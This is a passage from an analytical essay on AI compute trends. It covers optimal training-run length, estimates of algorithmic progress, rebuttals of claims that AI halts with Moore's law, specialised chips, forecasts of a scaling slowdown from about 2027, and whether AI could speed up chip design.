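which is largest when L = 1/ln r. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, r is about 4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

This matches Epoch AI's range of 6 to 14 months. Epoch AI expects leading training runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers added chips faster. A complete halt in price-performance improvement would cause the same slowdown. Slower chip improvement would loosen the limit a little, because developers would gain less by waiting for better hardware. With no hardware progress, the best length for a training run would be about 11 months.

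### Doing more with the same computing

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given result with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. A 3-fold yearly gain means that a developer needs a third as much computing a year later for the same performance. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing needed to train a model to a given level | 3 times (range 2 to 6) |
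| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | His own guess in 2025 | about 4 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | Computing needed to train a model to complete tasks of a given length | about 3.5 times |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of running a model at a given level, after removing competition and cheaper hardware | about 3 times |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* | Cost of matching a benchmark score that others have already reached | 16 to 60 times |

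*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that the estimates from Epoch AI, Amodei and *The Price of Progress* agree closely. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimates are of different things. A model that is cheaper to run is not always cheaper to train, and Amodei offered no measurement for his estimate.

The highest estimates apply to catching up with existing models. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. This saves a great deal of computing, but the larger model has to exist first. One commenter on the 60-fold estimate thought it too high, but also thought 3-fold too low for catching up, because estimates based on early training ignore distillation and later refinements. The lower figures are more relevant to how fast the leading models can improve.

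"Effective compute" is compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, or the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses this measure to argue that progress would continue even if spending levelled off. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

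Algorithms may improve more slowly with less new hardware, contrary to the argument's assumption. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* cites economist Robin Hanson's view that faster hardware causes much of the progress in algorithms, because it lets researchers test more ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how slower compute growth would delay increases in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time people need for them. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, which is possible only if algorithmic progress slows as well.

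The next table shows how much depends on this. Its last column assumes that if compute growth slows to a fifth of its present rate on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion.

| Growth in training compute | Thousandfold effective compute if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year | If algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
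| 1.4 times a year (spending frozen) | 4.8 years | 12 years |
| None (spending and chips frozen) | 6.3 years | Never |

The actual effect is probably between the two columns. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips can still run new experiments every day, so progress would not stop. But many methods that work in small tests fail in large ones, and a developer who can't afford large tests will find fewer methods that work at scale.

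### The claim that AI stops when Moore's law does

The engineer Eric Holloway argued in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019) that AI would soon reach a peak. His argument runs as follows:

1. The basic methods of AI date from the 1960s to the 1980s, so its recent success comes mostly from faster processors and more data.
2. Processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about anything, a theorem called the data processing inequality. An AI therefore improves only by taking in more data.
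3. The amount of data an AI can take in depends on processing speed, which depends on Moore's law.
4. Transistors cannot shrink for ever, so AI will stop improving or reach a point where further gains are not worth the cost.

The third step has failed most clearly. Transistor density took about six years to double after 2020, but training compute doubled about every five months because companies bought more and better chips. A contributor to AIwire (2017) used similar reasoning to predict that without a new kind of transistor, the improvement in computing would "slow to a crawl". But Nvidia's H100 from 2022 is eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as its V100 from 2017, and both chips use silicon transistors.

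The theorem in the second step is correct, but it does not limit AI in the way Holloway supposed. The rules of Go fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position. AlphaGo Zero started from those rules and learned to play at a superhuman level by playing itself. This added no information in the theorem's sense, but it let the program choose winning moves using information in the rules that nobody could use before. In much of mathematics and programming, a machine can likewise check an answer and learn from the result without new outside data.

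His first step is partly right, because backpropagation is old and researchers needed modern hardware to show what it could do. But the transformer appeared two years before he wrote, and even the lower estimates of algorithmic progress are too high for a field that relies only on old methods. AI also had not peaked by late 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering.

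*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* made a better forecast, even though it expected density to stop rising in 2021 or 2022. It wrongly gave the Landauer limit as the reason, when chips were nowhere near that limit. But it expected AI computing to keep getting about ten times cheaper every decade, because growing sales would make manufacturers more efficient. This was still too cautious, since improving by a factor of 1.4 a year gives a 29-fold gain in a decade. The forecast also assumed that sales of AI hardware would grow by about 15% a year and dismissed much of Nvidia's recent growth as a fad.

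### The hope for brain-like machines

Others welcomed the end of Moore's law. Rodney Brooks wrote that it "unleashes lots of new opportunities". The futurist John Smart expected it to move the field from machines that engineers design from the top down to what he called natural machine intelligence (Perlongo, 2016, *Why the death of Moore's Law could give birth to more human-like machines*).

In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017), James Aimone, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considered whether neuromorphic computing, which models chips and programs on the structure of the brain, could replace Moore's law. He admitted that brain-like hardware by itself might bring only a one-off gain in efficiency, whereas a replacement would have to keep improving. He thought it could do so through a feedback loop: better computers help neuroscientists record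 and analyse more neurons, their findings inspire better algorithms, and those algorithms make computers more useful. He knew of no equivalent of transistor density for measuring this progress, so he suggested measuring how little training data an algorithm needs.

Aimone expected the next advance to come from networks that handle time with internal feedback loops, as brain circuits do. Instead, language models came to use the transformer, which dropped such loops and therefore suited existing graphics processors. None of the 24 chip models in Epoch AI's sales data is neuromorphic, and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. Conventional AI chips kept getting better, so slower transistor scaling did not force companies to try something different.

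Aimone was right that the brain learns from far less data. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as a brain performs while growing up, by the unadjusted estimate in Cotra's report. Matching the brain's efficiency would equal about four years of growth in training compute at the present rate. It would equal more than 18 years if only price-performance were growing, so the incentive to study the brain will be much stronger once spending levels off. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 learned many things that no child does. Nobody yet knows how to match the brain's efficiency.

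### Specialised chips and better software

A less dramatic prediction is that specialised chips and better software will replace smaller transistors as the source of progress. The economist Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth made this prediction, and Charles Leiserson and colleagues made it separately. It has more evidence behind it than any of the other positions.

Specialised chips can make a supercomputer much faster at AI. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar speeds with 64-bit numbers, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with the 8-bit numbers that AI can use, because it has graphics processors and Fugaku does not. The speed of the top machine in the 64-bit ranking grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, while that of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, although AI budgets also grew faster.

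Users who need precise arithmetic, such as climate modellers, have gained much less than AI developers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that 64-bit speed doubled every 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of operation. Because prices also rose, speed per dollar grew by only 5 to 22% a year, compared with 41% at 16 bits. Better transistors benefited all users at the same time, but specialised chips favour those whose market is large enough to pay for its own design, especially AI developers, who are now chipmakers' best customers.

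Better algorithms have lowered the price of AI even more than cheaper hardware has. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues report in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and algorithms for about 3, which leaves a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for competition and other economic causes. Competition can only push prices down to cost, so its contribution must end even if the others continue.

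### Forecasts of a slowdown from about 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that more compute will keep improving AI systems' abilities as quickly. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He meant the gains from scaling, which could slow even if compute kept growing at its present rate.

His reason is that each gain takes much more compute than the last. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. A thousandfold rise would reduce the error by only 29%, since two such reductions halve it. Each halving would take 8.6 years if compute grew 5-fold a year, and 41 years if only price-performance grew. A small reduction in error can still make a model much more capable, so these figures do not measure how useful the extra compute is.

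Ord also expects dwindling gains from reinforcement learning, a newer training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. He estimated that developers could scale it up about tenfold before it used as much compute as the earlier stage of learning from text, and tenfold again after that. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer, so benchmark scores may exaggerate progress in other kinds of work.

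*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029, about when developers run out of natural text to train on. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The three-case calculation gives a similar result, with a thousandfold rise in compute taking 4.8 times as long once spending stops growing.

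Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits these forecasts. Growth in spending on AI chips fell from 3.1-fold to 1.6-fold, and growth in new computing capacity settled well below its 2023 rate. In the summer of 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Companies publish little about their training, though, so larger runs may have gone unreported. The Capabilities Index showed no slowdown by November 2026, but Ord had expected little change that year, so his forecast remains untested.

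The main counter-argument is economic. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, one participant quoted OpenAI's claim that more compute produces better models, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. If the value of better models grows as fast as their cost, investment can continue despite poor returns in accuracy. But this cycle can last only while AI's share of the economy can grow. After that, spending on AI can grow no faster than the economy, and compute growth falls back towards the rate at which chips improve.

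### AI that designs chips

AI might speed up the improvement in chip price-performance by designing the chips. This is a hardware version of the self-improvement loop that Kurzweil predicted and Holloway set out to refute. If AI designers doubled price-performance every year, a fixed budget would buy a thousand times as much computing power after 10 years instead of 20.

There is a good case that AI could supply the research labor the chip industry lacks. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density needed ever more researchers, and adding software that does a researcher's work would be much cheaper than adding people. AI has already changed the work of software researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

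AI has not yet had a visible effect on chips. Since 2023, performance per dollar at 8-bit precision has grown at close to its pre-2021 rate. Any effect should take time to appear, because engineers settle a chip's design well before it goes on sale. Much of the remaining work is also physical. An AI can propose a layout in minutes, but a factory still has to process the wafers, raise the yield and test the result, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

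Transistors also limit how much better design can improve chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become at most about 207 times as efficient as the H100. If AI made efficiency double every year, chips would reach that limit about eight years after the H100 instead of 21. To go beyond it, the AI would have to design a different kind of hardware, such as reversible circuits.
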